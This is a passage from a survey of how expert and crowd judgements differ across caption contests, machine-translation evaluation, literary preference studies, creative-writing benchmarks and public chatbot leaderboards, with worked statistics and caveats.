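Both of the lower intervals include the five experts' averages, 78.0% and 61.6%, but the two low scores together are harder to attribute to chance. An expert of average accuracy would get 15 or fewer of the 30 crowd-ranked questions right only about 2% of the time. For a somewhat weaker expert, with true accuracies of 70% and 55%, the chance is about 11%. Bad luck could explain the result only in combination with ordinary variation between experts.

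If the expert did answer all 350 narrow-gap questions, a score of 40% would be well below chance. It would mean the expert reliably preferred the captions that the crowd ranked lower, and nothing in the five experts' results suggests such a preference.

The pairs probably don't explain the conflict. The model o3 took both versions of the test, scoring 67.0% and 69.1% on wide-gap pairs and 55.9% and 54.6% on narrow-gap pairs. The two sets therefore seem to have been about equally hard. The five experts' pairs were a little easier than either set because they always included the crowd's first or thirtieth choice.

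The expert's perfect score on the 2023 pairs is also weaker evidence of an editor's taste than it seems. Someone with long professional experience of the contest may remember which captions the magazine printed, and could pick those without judging them. If the questions followed the usual mix, about four of the 15 had a crowd favourite as the right answer, so the expert agreed with the crowd on those.

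The five-expert study deserves more weight for predicting how experts will judge crowd-ranked captions, because it had more judges and more questions, and its average doesn't depend on one person's quirks. But Zhou and colleagues gave their experts no editor pairs, and Vural and colleagues gave both kinds of pair to only one person. A fair test of whether experts side with the editors over the crowd would need several experts who didn't remember the finalists to judge both kinds.

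## Telling rater mistakes from differences of taste

When a voter and an editor disagree about a caption, one of them may have missed the joke, or both may have understood it and liked it to different degrees. Proving which happened is hard with a caption but often easy with a translation, because a bilingual reader can compare the translation with the source text. If the translation drops a "not" from the original, a rater who gives it full marks has made a mistake, whatever their taste in prose.

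Translation researchers have also spent years comparing expert raters with less expert ones. Most of their data comes from WMT, an annual conference on machine translation that ranks competing systems.

### One overall score or a list of errors

In the simpler procedure, a rater reads a segment, usually a sentence or short passage, and gives it one score. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers scored segments from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar).

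In the more detailed procedure, called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators highlight each error and give it a category, such as accuracy, fluency or style. They also judge how serious it is. A major error could mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but harmless. Freitag and colleagues calculated a segment's score as

$$\text{MQM}=25N+5M+m+0.1p$$

where *M* is the number of major errors, *m* the number of minor errors and *p* the number of minor punctuation errors, which *m* leaves out. *N* is 1 if the segment is too garbled to analyse and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

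Suppose a German medicine leaflet reads "Nehmen Sie die Tabletten nicht vor dem Essen ein," which means "Do not take the tablets before eating." Translation A is "Take the tablets before the food." Translation B is "Don't take the tablets on an empty stomach."

A hurried crowd worker might give A 5 out of 6 because it is readable and follows the German closely, and give the freer B only 4. A professional using MQM would mark the missing "not" in A as a major accuracy error (5 points) and "the food" as a minor style error (1 point), for a total of 6 error points. The same professional might find no errors in B, which would then score 0 and rank above A.

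Anyone who reads German can confirm that the "not" is missing, but whether "the food" is awkward is partly a matter of taste. MQM also has a "neutral" level with a weight of zero for pure preferences, so a professional who prefers "before meals" in B can record that without lowering B's score.

### How professionals changed the ranking

Freitag and colleagues rescored translations from WMT's 2020 competition, covering 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. They compared ten sets of translations for each language pair. People wrote three of the German sets and two of the English sets, and machines produced the rest.

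WMT's original ratings came from 100 researchers and translators for German and 115 crowd workers for English. Freitag and colleagues collected three new sets of ratings. Crowd workers (276 for German and 70 for English) gave each segment one overall score, and so did six professionals in each language pair. Another six professionals in each pair used MQM.

WMT's raters had placed one human translation last of ten in German and another last of nine in English. Under MQM these rose to third and second, and every human translation beat every machine. The published rankings also show how many pairs of systems each method put in the opposite order to MQM:

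| Method | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT ratings | 16 of 45 pairs | 18 of 36 pairs |
| Crowd workers, one score | 4 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Professionals, one score | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45, with one tie |

Professionals produced nearly the same ranking whether they marked errors or gave a single score, so the choice of raters evidently mattered more than the procedure. Their advantage over the crowd workers may come partly from lower noise, since three professionals rated each segment but only one crowd worker did.

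WMT's original Chinese–English ranking agreed with MQM no more often than chance. But those raters had compared each translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese source, so they could not have caught errors that are detectable only by reading the source. For German, crowd workers who gave each translation a single score produced a ranking close to the professionals' ranking.

The German scores also suggest that the crowd workers missed errors. The workers gave the best human translation 5.31, close to the professionals' 5.16, but gave the weakest machine translation 4.85, where the professionals gave 3.32. If the workers were simply more generous, both of their scores should be clearly higher than the professionals'. Missed errors would mainly raise the weak translation's score, as happened here. But workers who noticed the errors and didn't mind them, or who clicked 5 without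 reading, would produce a similar pattern.

Freitag and colleagues also tested automatic metrics (programs that score translations). Most of them matched MQM's ranking of the machine systems better than WMT's human ratings did. Their average rank correlation with MQM was 0.64 for German and 0.44 for English, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. When the human translations were included, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.16. The metrics were therefore useful for comparing machine systems with one another but poor at ranking the better human translations above them.

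### What WMT has used since

By 2025 WMT had moved most of its evaluation to Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters mark major and minor errors and then give a score from 0 to 100. That year's general translation task used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Many of the raters were professional translators. Others were linguists, students or bilingual speakers with a good record on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka.

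For the 2026 conference, WMT (2026) planned to have raters compare translations side by side and to sample weaker systems less and less, much as the caption contest does with weak captions. It also treats a failure to follow the instructions supplied with a text as an error, so what counts as a mistake depends partly on the organisers' rules. WMT uses the errors that raters mark as the correct answers when it tests automatic error detectors.

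Two studies of English–Russian translation show how much the choice of raters still matters. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had professional translators rate eight systems from WMT's 2024 competition. The professionals found an average of 4.66 errors per segment, while WMT's own raters had found 0.65. In-house raters, who weren't required to have translation experience, found 3.34 using nearly the same procedure as WMT's raters, so differences in procedure can't explain most of the gap. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, which made one of the eight systems.

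A group of raters that marks more errors could be more observant or just fussier. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to tell by measuring how much each group's marks overlapped with those of expert linguists.

| Raters | Share of experts' marked errors they found | Share of their own marks that matched an expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 46.8% | 44.3% |
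| Untrained raters, translations side by side | 39.3% | 47.1% |
| Untrained raters, one translation at a time | 31.8% | 46.4% |
| WMT's raters | 12.3% | 61.9% |

The less expert groups mostly marked too little. What they did mark matched an expert's marks at least as often as another expert's marks did. If they had different ideas of what an error is, they should often have marked things that the experts accepted. The results therefore fit missed errors better than a difference in taste, although raters who noticed small faults and decided not to mark them would produce the same results.

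### Tests that separate mistakes from taste

Researchers can plant an error in a good translation, for instance by deleting "not", and see whether a rater lowers the score. A rater who doesn't lower it has made a mistake. Passing this check shows that a rater is paying attention, though they may still miss subtler errors. Kocmi and colleagues dropped WMT's quality checks in 2025 because of their cost and low reliability, and instead had every rater score the same set of translations. Comparing those scores shows how harsh and consistent the raters are relative to one another, but not which of them is right.

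Another option is to give the same raters more time. If they then catch the missing "not", their earlier score was a mistake. If their scores don't change, the disagreement may be a matter of taste, or the raters may lack a skill that extra time doesn't provide. The professionals in the study by Popov, Negodin and colleagues spent a median of 6.3 minutes per segment, compared with 2.5 minutes for the in-house raters and 34 seconds for WMT's. These were different people, so the comparison can't separate the effect of time from that of skill. The effects of extra training are even harder to interpret, because a course that teaches raters to spot omissions may also teach them to dislike literal translations. Researchers should therefore count changes on checkable errors separately from changes on style.

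Asking the same person twice measures momentary noise. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored English–Japanese translations, some of them more than once. When three translations appeared side by side, a translator's two scores for the same translation differed by an average of 10.5 points out of 100, and two different translators' scores differed by 17.0. If the differences follow a bell curve, momentary noise accounts for about (10.5/17.0)², or 38%, of the variance in disagreement between translators. The true share may be higher, because the repeats came from the same document and the translators may have remembered their first scores.

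The remaining 62% comes from stable differences between the translators. These could be differences in taste or harshness, but a translator who always overlooks the same kind of error would also give consistent scores.

If members of each group agree with one another more than with the other group, the groups differ systematically, but the difference may still come from a shared mistake. In 2025, WMT's four English–Serbian raters had a correlation of 0.57, the fifth highest of twelve language pairs. Yet a translation researcher who went through their work found that they had left some words that don't exist in Serbian unmarked and had marked some correct passages as errors. The researcher then rescored nine translations of 40 documents and concluded that the official scores had probably underrated the human translation. This is only one person's judgement, although others can easily check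 whether a word exists.

The most direct test is to show raters what they may have missed. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable procedure, in which a translator reviews and edits error marks made earlier by themselves, another translator or a machine. If a rater accepts an error that someone else found, the first judgement was probably a mistake. If the rater understands the objection and still rejects it, the two people probably have different standards.

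Raters may also accept a mark out of deference. Researchers can check for this by mixing in some false marks. If raters accept 80% of the marks on real errors and 10% of the false ones, they are mostly judging the evidence. If they accept 80% of both, the test gives no information about their original judgements. Researchers can also have raters review their own earlier marks as a second comparison, since people find some errors just by looking again.

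### Experts' mistakes and habits

Experts also miss errors. In the study by Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, an expert found fewer than half of the errors another expert had marked, and about two thirds of the more serious ones. The six professionals who used MQM to score Chinese–English translations for Freitag and colleagues also differed in harshness. Their average penalties ranged from 3.50 to 6.27 points per segment, a wider gap than the 1.6 points between the best human translation and the best machine translation. These differences did little to distort the ranking, because each professional scored all ten systems on the same documents.

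A harder objection is that professional translators may share habits that ordinary readers don't. One of the German translations was a deliberately free paraphrase of an existing human translation. Professionals ranked it third and crowd workers fifth. Freitag and colleagues attribute this to a crowd bias towards literal translations, which are easier to check. But professionals may also value free wording because of their training, and favour human translations because people with similar training wrote them.

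The error categories suggest that differences of taste explain only a small part of the human translators' lead in 2020. Accuracy errors, which a reader can check against the source, accounted for about 66% of the gap between human and machine scores in German and 72% in English. Awkward style accounted for about 10% in German and less in English.

Taste may matter more as machine translations improve. In 2025 the human translation was in the top-ranked group in only six of the 15 language pairs where WMT had one, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that raters' stylistic preferences may be part of the reason. Two raters who agree on every error could still disagree about which translation is better if they weight accuracy and fluency differently. In the Russian study by Popov, Negodin and colleagues, professionals gave the best machine, Dubformer, 83.65 for accuracy and 84.08 for fluency, and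 the human translation 80.81 and 87.08. With equal weights, the human translation scores higher by less than a tenth of a point. If accuracy counts for more than about 51% of the total, the machine scores higher.

### Applying the tests to captions

A researcher can find out whether a voter understood a caption, even though no source text can prove that the caption is funny. Suppose a cartoon shows a whale on a therapist's couch, with the caption "He's obsessed with me." The joke depends on Captain Ahab, who hunts the whale in *Moby-Dick*. After the vote, the researcher could ask each voter who "he" is. A voter who clicked "unfunny" and has no idea missed the joke, while one who clicked "unfunny" but answers "Ahab" has a different taste from the people who liked it.

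To test whether voters missed the allusion, researchers could show half of a new group a sentence about *Moby-Dick* before the cartoon, and the other half an unrelated sentence. This is a stronger test than explaining the joke and asking for a second vote, because explanations tend to spoil jokes. Suppose the caption averages 1.7 in the first half and 1.3 in the second, with 100 voters in each. With the standard deviation of 0.7 used earlier, the standard error of that gap is about 0.1, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The sentence might also make voters expect a whale joke, so the researchers should include other whale captions that don't depend on the book. If the averages for those captions rise by the same amount, the missing allusion wasn't the cause.

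The public voting data records how long each vote took, so it allows an easier first check. If captions with allusions do much worse in quick votes than in slow ones, and plain captions don't, some of the low ratings are probably mistakes. But slow voters may also be better read, so this evidence would be weaker than a randomised test.

Whether a missed allusion makes the crowd label wrong depends on what the benchmark is for. A low score for a joke that most people don't get is correct if the aim is to predict which captions the public will enjoy, but the votes behind it are errors, however many there are, if the aim is to measure what people would enjoy once they understood the joke.

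Editors need testing too, and a researcher could do this by showing them captions they had rejected, explaining any allusions, and asking whether they would now choose differently. An editor who had skimmed past the whale joke and now wants it as a finalist made a mistake the first time. An editor who understood the joke but rejected it because 40 people sent it in was applying the contest's rules. The researcher would have to ask that editor to judge the joke again, ignoring how many people had the same idea, to learn whether the editor also found it less funny.

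## What experts and general readers prefer in written work

Fiction has no source text to check a judgement against, so it is harder to tell why experts and general readers disagree. The clearest evidence comes from studies that ask both groups about the same pairs of texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this with literary prose in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. The two groups had opposite preferences when the AI text came from an ordinary chatbot model, but they agreed once the researchers had trained a model on each author's books.

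### The same excerpts judged by both groups

The experts were 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes. They wrote excerpts of up to 450 words imitating 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Three writers imitated each author, working from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, received the same instructions.

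The researchers paired each human excerpt with an AI one and hid who wrote which. Three of the MFA writers and 19 to 21 general readers judged each pair. The writers never judged their own work, and the general readers were drawn from 516 American and British college graduates on Prolific. For quality, readers saw only the two excerpts and chose the better written one. For style, they also saw a passage by the author being imitated and chose the closer imitation. Everyone had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who rushed or used AI to write their explanations.

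In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, then compared excerpts from these models with the same human-written excerpts.

They reported the results as odds ratios, where a value above 1 favours the AI. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability *p*, the ratio compares the odds of choosing AI with the odds of choosing the human:

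$$\text{OR}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The squaring makes preferences look stronger than they are. An odds ratio of 0.13 means that the experts chose the human excerpt about 73% of the time, a preference of less than three to one rather than the nearly eight to one it seems to show. The next table converts all the odds ratios this way. For the fine-tuned models, the results match the percentages that Chakrabarty and colleagues published.

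| Question and AI system | MFA writers: odds ratio | MFA writers choosing AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, prompted models | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

Human writers would rank above the prompted models on a quality leaderboard based on expert labels, but below them on one based on general readers' labels. The fine-tuned models would rank above the human writers on both. The gap between the two groups on quality was about 30 percentage points with the prompted models and 12 with the fine-tuned ones. Any estimate of how far experts and the public differ therefore applies only to the systems tested, and the gap could be different for systems released since 2024.

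Training was not the only difference between the two rounds, because the second covered fewer authors and only one of the three models. But when the researchers compared the rounds author by author, the AI's share of quality votes rose for 24 of the 30 authors, by a median of 13.4 points. General readers cast most of those votes, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the experts. The second round also used only one excerpt from each fine-tuned model, or 30 in total.

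### Disagreement inside each group

General readers hardly agreed with one another. Their Fleiss's kappa on the quality of the prompted models' excerpts was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA writers. Two general readers chose the same excerpt about 55% of the time, and two MFA writers did so about 77% of the time.

Averaging makes up for most of the lower agreement among general readers. If kappa is treated as the reliability of a single reader, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.62 for 19 general readers and 0.68 for three MFA writers. The two labels were about equally reliable, although the general readers' label needed about six times as many people.

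The results are good evidence of a systematic difference between the experts' and general readers' labels. Noise can't move a group's result past 50%, and the general readers' 57% has a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 59%. With the fine-tuned models, the general readers' result was also further from 50% than the experts', whereas careless judging by the general readers would have brought it closer.

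Its cause is less clear. Chakrabarty and colleagues point to recognisable AI style. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted models' excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and excerpts with high detector scores tended to get low approval from the MFA writers but not from general readers. But that correlation adds little, because the detector never flagged human writing and nearly always flagged prompted AI writing, which makes its score nearly equivalent to a label for who wrote the excerpt. The score's odds ratio for quality is 0.13, the same as in the main result.

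Among the MFA writers, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between detector score and preference in the first round and almost none of it in the second. Clichés were evidently part of what put the experts off, but most of the link has some other source.

The experts were also judging the work of people with the same training, and may have favoured a style that their programmes teach. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same experts preferred the fine-tuned models' writing to that of their peers.

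### Readers as sets of weights

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to identify what each kind of reader rewards. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, reading difficulty, variety of topics and changes of mood. They then treated a reader's opinion of a text as a weighted sum:

$$U_j(x)=\sum_{f} w_{jf}\,x_f$$

Here $x_f$ is the amount of feature *f* in text *x*, and $w_{jf}$ is how much reader *j* cares about it. Suppose one story scores 0.9 for readability and 0.2 for changes of mood, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. A reader with weights of 0.8 for readability and 0.2 for changes of mood gives the stories overall scores of 0.76 and 0.48 and prefers the first. A reader with the weights reversed gives them 0.34 and 0.72 and prefers the second, so the two readers can disagree without either making a mistake.

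Marco and colleagues used the sum only as a starting idea. For each of 101 readers in five existing datasets, they took every pair of texts that the reader had scored differently, calculated the difference in each feature, and trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict which text the reader had scored higher. They used how much the trees relied on each feature as the reader's weight for it. These weights show that a feature mattered but not whether the reader wanted more or less of it, so the researchers inferred the direction from the texts that each group tended to favour.

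Sorting the readers by their weights, without any information about their expertise, produced two groups. One, mostly lay readers, relied on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, and seemed to like elaborate sentences that were still easy to read. The other, mostly critics and professional writers, relied more on variety of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and mood, and favoured texts with a less cheerful average tone and more emotional variation. Creative writing students fell into both groups.

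However, critics and lay readers did not judge the same texts in any of the five datasets. The lay readers included business students comparing film synopses by ordinary writers with those of a small, older language model, and they preferred the AI text in 57.6% of comparisons. The critics compared GPT-4's writing with that of the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron, or several models' writing with stories from *The New Yorker*, and preferred the AI text in 13.1% and 2.2% of comparisons, respectively.

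This could create two profiles even if all readers had the same taste. On the mood scale, where higher means more positive, GPT-4's synopses averaged 0.78 and Pron's 0.05. Anyone who preferred Pron for any reason would appear to care about mood, because mood separates the two writers so well. The finding that lay readers value a rich vocabulary also needs rechecking, because the published averages for vocabulary diversity in the business students' data are negative, which is impossible under the measure's definition.

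Marco and colleagues offer a plausible account of how the tastes of experts and general readers might differ, but Chakrabarty and colleagues have stronger evidence that they do. Because both groups read the same excerpts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, fitting reader weights to its judgements would combine that account with the stronger evidence.

### New phrases and phrases that don't fit

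In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers marked whether expressions in short passages were novel, whether they made sense alone, and whether they were pragmatic, meaning that they made sense and sounded natural in context. For example, "Despite being sad, Alice" is a normal phrase, but it isn't pragmatic right after a sentence saying that Alice felt great. The writers objected to a line in which GPT-5 described a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs".

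The researchers then had GPT-5 list the novel and the non-pragmatic expressions in new passages. They divided each count by the passage's length and tested whether the difference in these rates between two passages predicted which one readers preferred. For reader preferences, they used 450 judgements by three expert writers comparing human and AI imitations of famous authors, and 450 votes from the chatbot leaderboard LMArena.

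| GPT-5's score | Odds ratio, experts | Odds ratio, crowd |
|---|---|---|
| More novel expressions | 1.88 (*p* = 0.014) | 1.24 (*p* = 0.054) |
| More non-pragmatic expressions | 0.95 (*p* = 0.83) | 0.77 (*p* = 0.020) |

Experts and the crowd both tended to prefer more novel writing, though the crowd result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold. Only the crowd tended to prefer writing with fewer non-pragmatic expressions (phrases that don't fit). Saakyan and colleagues suggest that the two groups may differ in how they identify these phrases.

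The evidence for such a difference is weak. A result can be significant in one group and not in the other without the groups differing significantly. On the statistical model's scale, the two effects of non-pragmatic expressions differ by 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.26.

GPT-5 was also poor at finding these expressions. On a measure that combines the share of the writers' marks a model finds with the share of its own marks that are right, it scored 13.5 out of 100 for non-pragmatic expressions and 41.3 for novel ones, compared with 2.3 and 9.6 for random guessing. The professional writers cared about fit, since only 5% of their "novel" marks went to expressions they also marked as non-pragmatic. The score may have failed to predict the experts' choices because GPT-5 mistook deliberate literary oddities for errors, which would matter less in the chatbot texts that the crowd compared.

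### Prizes, votes and written criteria

Studies of fiction alone can't show whether experts and crowds differ in the same way in other fields. Spangher and colleagues compared labels in seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They divided the labels into expert curation, gatekeeper verdicts and community votes. In expert curation, editors or judges pick the best few from a pool. In gatekeeper verdicts, someone accepts or rejects each submission. Community votes add up the choices of many people. For academic papers, the three kinds of label are prizes, conference acceptance and citations, respectively.

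For each label, they trained one model on written criteria, such as "compares to appropriate baselines", which a language model scored for every text, together with simple automatic checks. They trained a fuller model that also read the text itself. The share of the predictable signal that the criteria capture is

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}}-0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}}-0.5}$$

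An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For votes on Reddit stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the criteria's share of the model's gain over guessing is 0.165/0.292, or 57%. The rest is preference that a model can learn from examples but that the researchers' criteria missed. Uniform random noise in a label would shrink the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so a low share doesn't by itself indicate a noisy label.

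The criteria captured 64% of the predictable signal in paper prizes, 61% in acceptance and 58% in citations. This order fits a wider pattern across 28 tasks, in which the criteria captured the largest share for expert curation and the smallest for community votes, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.011). The contrast was much larger in fiction, where the criteria captured all the predictable signal in editors' best-of lists.

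Spangher and colleagues favour an explanation from the sociologist Harry Collins, who argued that large groups share unwritten norms. A simpler possibility is that committee members lean towards reasons they can state because they have to justify their choices to one another. Humour is an exception to the pattern, since criteria captured about 85% of the predictable signal in Reddit votes on jokes, well above the figure for paper prizes.

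The rank correlation of 0.47 mentioned earlier compares the criteria that predict prizes with those that predict citations. Spangher and colleagues ranked the criteria by how well they predicted each label and compared the two lists:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of criteria and *d* is the difference between a criterion's two ranks. Suppose five criteria, ranked by how well they predict prizes, are originality, rigour, clarity, useful data and topical subject. If useful data ranks first for predicting citations and the others keep their order, the correlation is 0.4, a little below the actual figure. Spangher and colleagues call the actual correlation weak, but "moderate" is a fairer description because prize committees and citing authors still seem to reward many of the same things.

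### Whether a rubric would favour the experts

If written criteria capture more of the experts' choices than of the public's, a model that judges by a written rubric might seem to agree with experts more than with the public. This is an inference from the results of Spangher and colleagues, who didn't test it directly.

Another result supports this. When the criteria and the full model picked different papers from the same group, the full model picked the highly cited paper 4.4 times as often as the criteria did. For papers that conference organisers had chosen for a spotlight, the ratio was only 1.3. Relying on the criteria alone therefore reduced accuracy much more when the target was a community vote, in this case citations, than when it was the organisers' choice.

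Criteria can capture a larger share of the predictable signal in editors' choices than in Reddit's votes and still agree with the editors less often. If the full model and the criteria both predicted editors' story choices with an AUC of 0.60, the criteria would capture 100% of the predictable signal in those choices, compared with 57% in Reddit's votes. They would still match the editors in only 60% of pairs and Reddit in 66.5%, so they would look closer to the crowd. This could easily happen, because Spangher and colleagues found that expert selections were often the hardest labels to predict.

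They also searched for the best criteria for each label separately. A developer who uses one rubric for everything would favour whichever group's preferences it matches. For example, a rubric that rewards clear structure and a quick payoff could suit casual readers better than critics.

### Reddit votes and trained evaluators

Two benchmarks for creative writing take their labels from different groups of people. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses upvotes on stories posted to Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum. WritingPreferenceBench, introduced in *Beyond Correctness*, uses scores from 11 trained evaluators.

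| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | Reddit upvotes | Three trained evaluators per text |
| Texts | Stories by people | Texts by 20 AI models |
| Genres | Answers to story prompts | 51 kinds, from poetry to advertising |
| Test pairs | 2,480 in English | 1,200 in English, 600 in Chinese |
| Average of general-purpose AI judges | 66.9% | 53.9% |
| Best general-purpose AI judge | 73.1% | 68.7% (English) |
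| Best reward model | 78% | 81.8% (English) |

Upvotes need substantial cleaning before they can serve as a label. Older stories have had more time to collect upvotes, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar totals. The preferred story was still longer in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted which story was preferred.

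The cleaning made a large difference. A small model trained on pairs matched by neither date nor length levelled off at 65% on the test, even with nine times as much training data. A model trained on pairs matched by date but not length reached 70% and strongly favoured longer stories.

Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs. The winners often had a twist, a joke or clever wordplay, while many losers were dry or confusing. Grammatical errors rarely distinguished winners from losers. They caution that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that people upvote for social reasons as well as literary ones.

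WritingPreferenceBench trained its evaluators for eight hours, during which they scored 50 practice texts and discussed their disagreements. They then scored each text from 0 to 3. Only original, stylish work gets a 3, and a well-structured but predictable text gets a 2, even if the evaluator prefers it. A pair enters the benchmark if at least two of the three evaluators agree on which text is better and the scores differ by at least one point. The resulting labels are consistent, but partly because the evaluators were taught to value the same things.

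The benchmark's designers also screened out texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length. Length may still indicate which text was preferred, because the lengths of the preferred English texts vary three times as much as those of the rejected ones. An unusually long text is therefore probably a preferred one.

The two benchmarks in the table differ too much to show that AI judges share Reddit's taste but not the experts'. One compares stories by different people, and the other compares the output of AI models, which may be more alike. The judges were also different models with different instructions. Fein and colleagues tried six prompts, half of which told the judge to predict Reddit's votes, and kept the most accurate prompt for each family of models. In *Beyond Correctness*, the judges had to choose based on creativity, style and emotional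 effect, and received no description of the audience.

The benchmarks also give different results on whether reasoning helps. In LitBench, training a reward model to write an explanation before choosing lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. In WritingPreferenceBench, the best reward model writes out its reasoning first, but two others that do so scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and general-purpose models with extended reasoning did no better than those without it. These results don't clearly support the idea that experts' choices follow criteria that can be put into words and the crowd's don't.

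Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, came closer to testing the effect of a rubric. They gave part of WritingPreferenceBench to eight AI judges, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with and without a written rubric. Average accuracy was 57.7% without the rubric and 57.8% with it. Only GPT-5.2 improved, from 52.7% to 57.2%. This was a favourable test of whether rubrics bring judges closer to experts, because the evaluators behind the labels had used a rubric themselves. Chen and colleagues didn't run the same comparison on crowd labels, so a rubric could still make judges agree less with the public.

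Some of the low scores reflect position bias rather than taste. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the two texts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same position again in 62% of pairs. Each such pair counts as half right, which pulls the score towards 50%. To reach its overall 58.4%, the model must have matched the evaluators' choices in about 72% of the remaining pairs.

Neither benchmark measures how well its labels predict what other readers prefer. Fein and colleagues partly tested this by having GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write many stories for each of 40 prompts. Their Reddit-trained reward model ranked the stories, and 46 American and British crowd workers compared the best and worst for each prompt. The workers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%, a small margin for stories from opposite ends of the ranking. The margin may be small because Reddit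 users and paid workers have different tastes, or because a model trained on human stories is worse at judging AI ones.

Developers are nevertheless starting to build Reddit's preferences into general reward models. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used LitBench's training pairs as one source of training data and its test pairs as one of seven benchmarks. A higher LitBench score for such a model could mean that it judges fiction better, or only that it has learned one forum's preferences.

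## Who votes on public chatbot leaderboards

On a public chatbot leaderboard, the same person writes the question, reads two answers and votes for the better one. The crowd label therefore depends on who visits the site and what they ask. A developer who learns the visitors' tastes can train a model to suit them.

The best-known leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and, in early 2026, Arena. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes in total. Its revenue was then running at $100 million a year, which *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) attributes to a paid evaluation service.

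### How votes become a ranking

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original procedure. A visitor sees answers from two models and can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model described earlier. On the chess-style scale that Arena uses, its formula is

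$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two models' scores. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. The fitting program looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one.

The scores also predict the results of matches that never took place. If model A beats B 60% of the time, A is about 70 points ahead. If B beats C equally often, A should be about 141 points ahead of C and beat it 69% of the time. This works only if one score per model is enough to describe what voters want. If the people who compared A with B had different tastes from those who compared B with C, the prediction could be wrong.

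Scores at the top are very close. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site. By the formula, voters would choose Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 in 50.3% of comparisons. Kimi K3, in twelfth place with 1489 points, would beat Fable 5 about 47% of the time.

### What is known about the voters

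The voting data researchers have analysed don't include voters' ages or occupations. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. They expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone grew from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. The paper also describes the users as leaning towards software developers. One sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

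A small number of people cast many of the votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.8 million votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes on pairs of models that did not change during that period. The identifiers come from network addresses, so an office may count as one voter and a person with a phone and a laptop as two.

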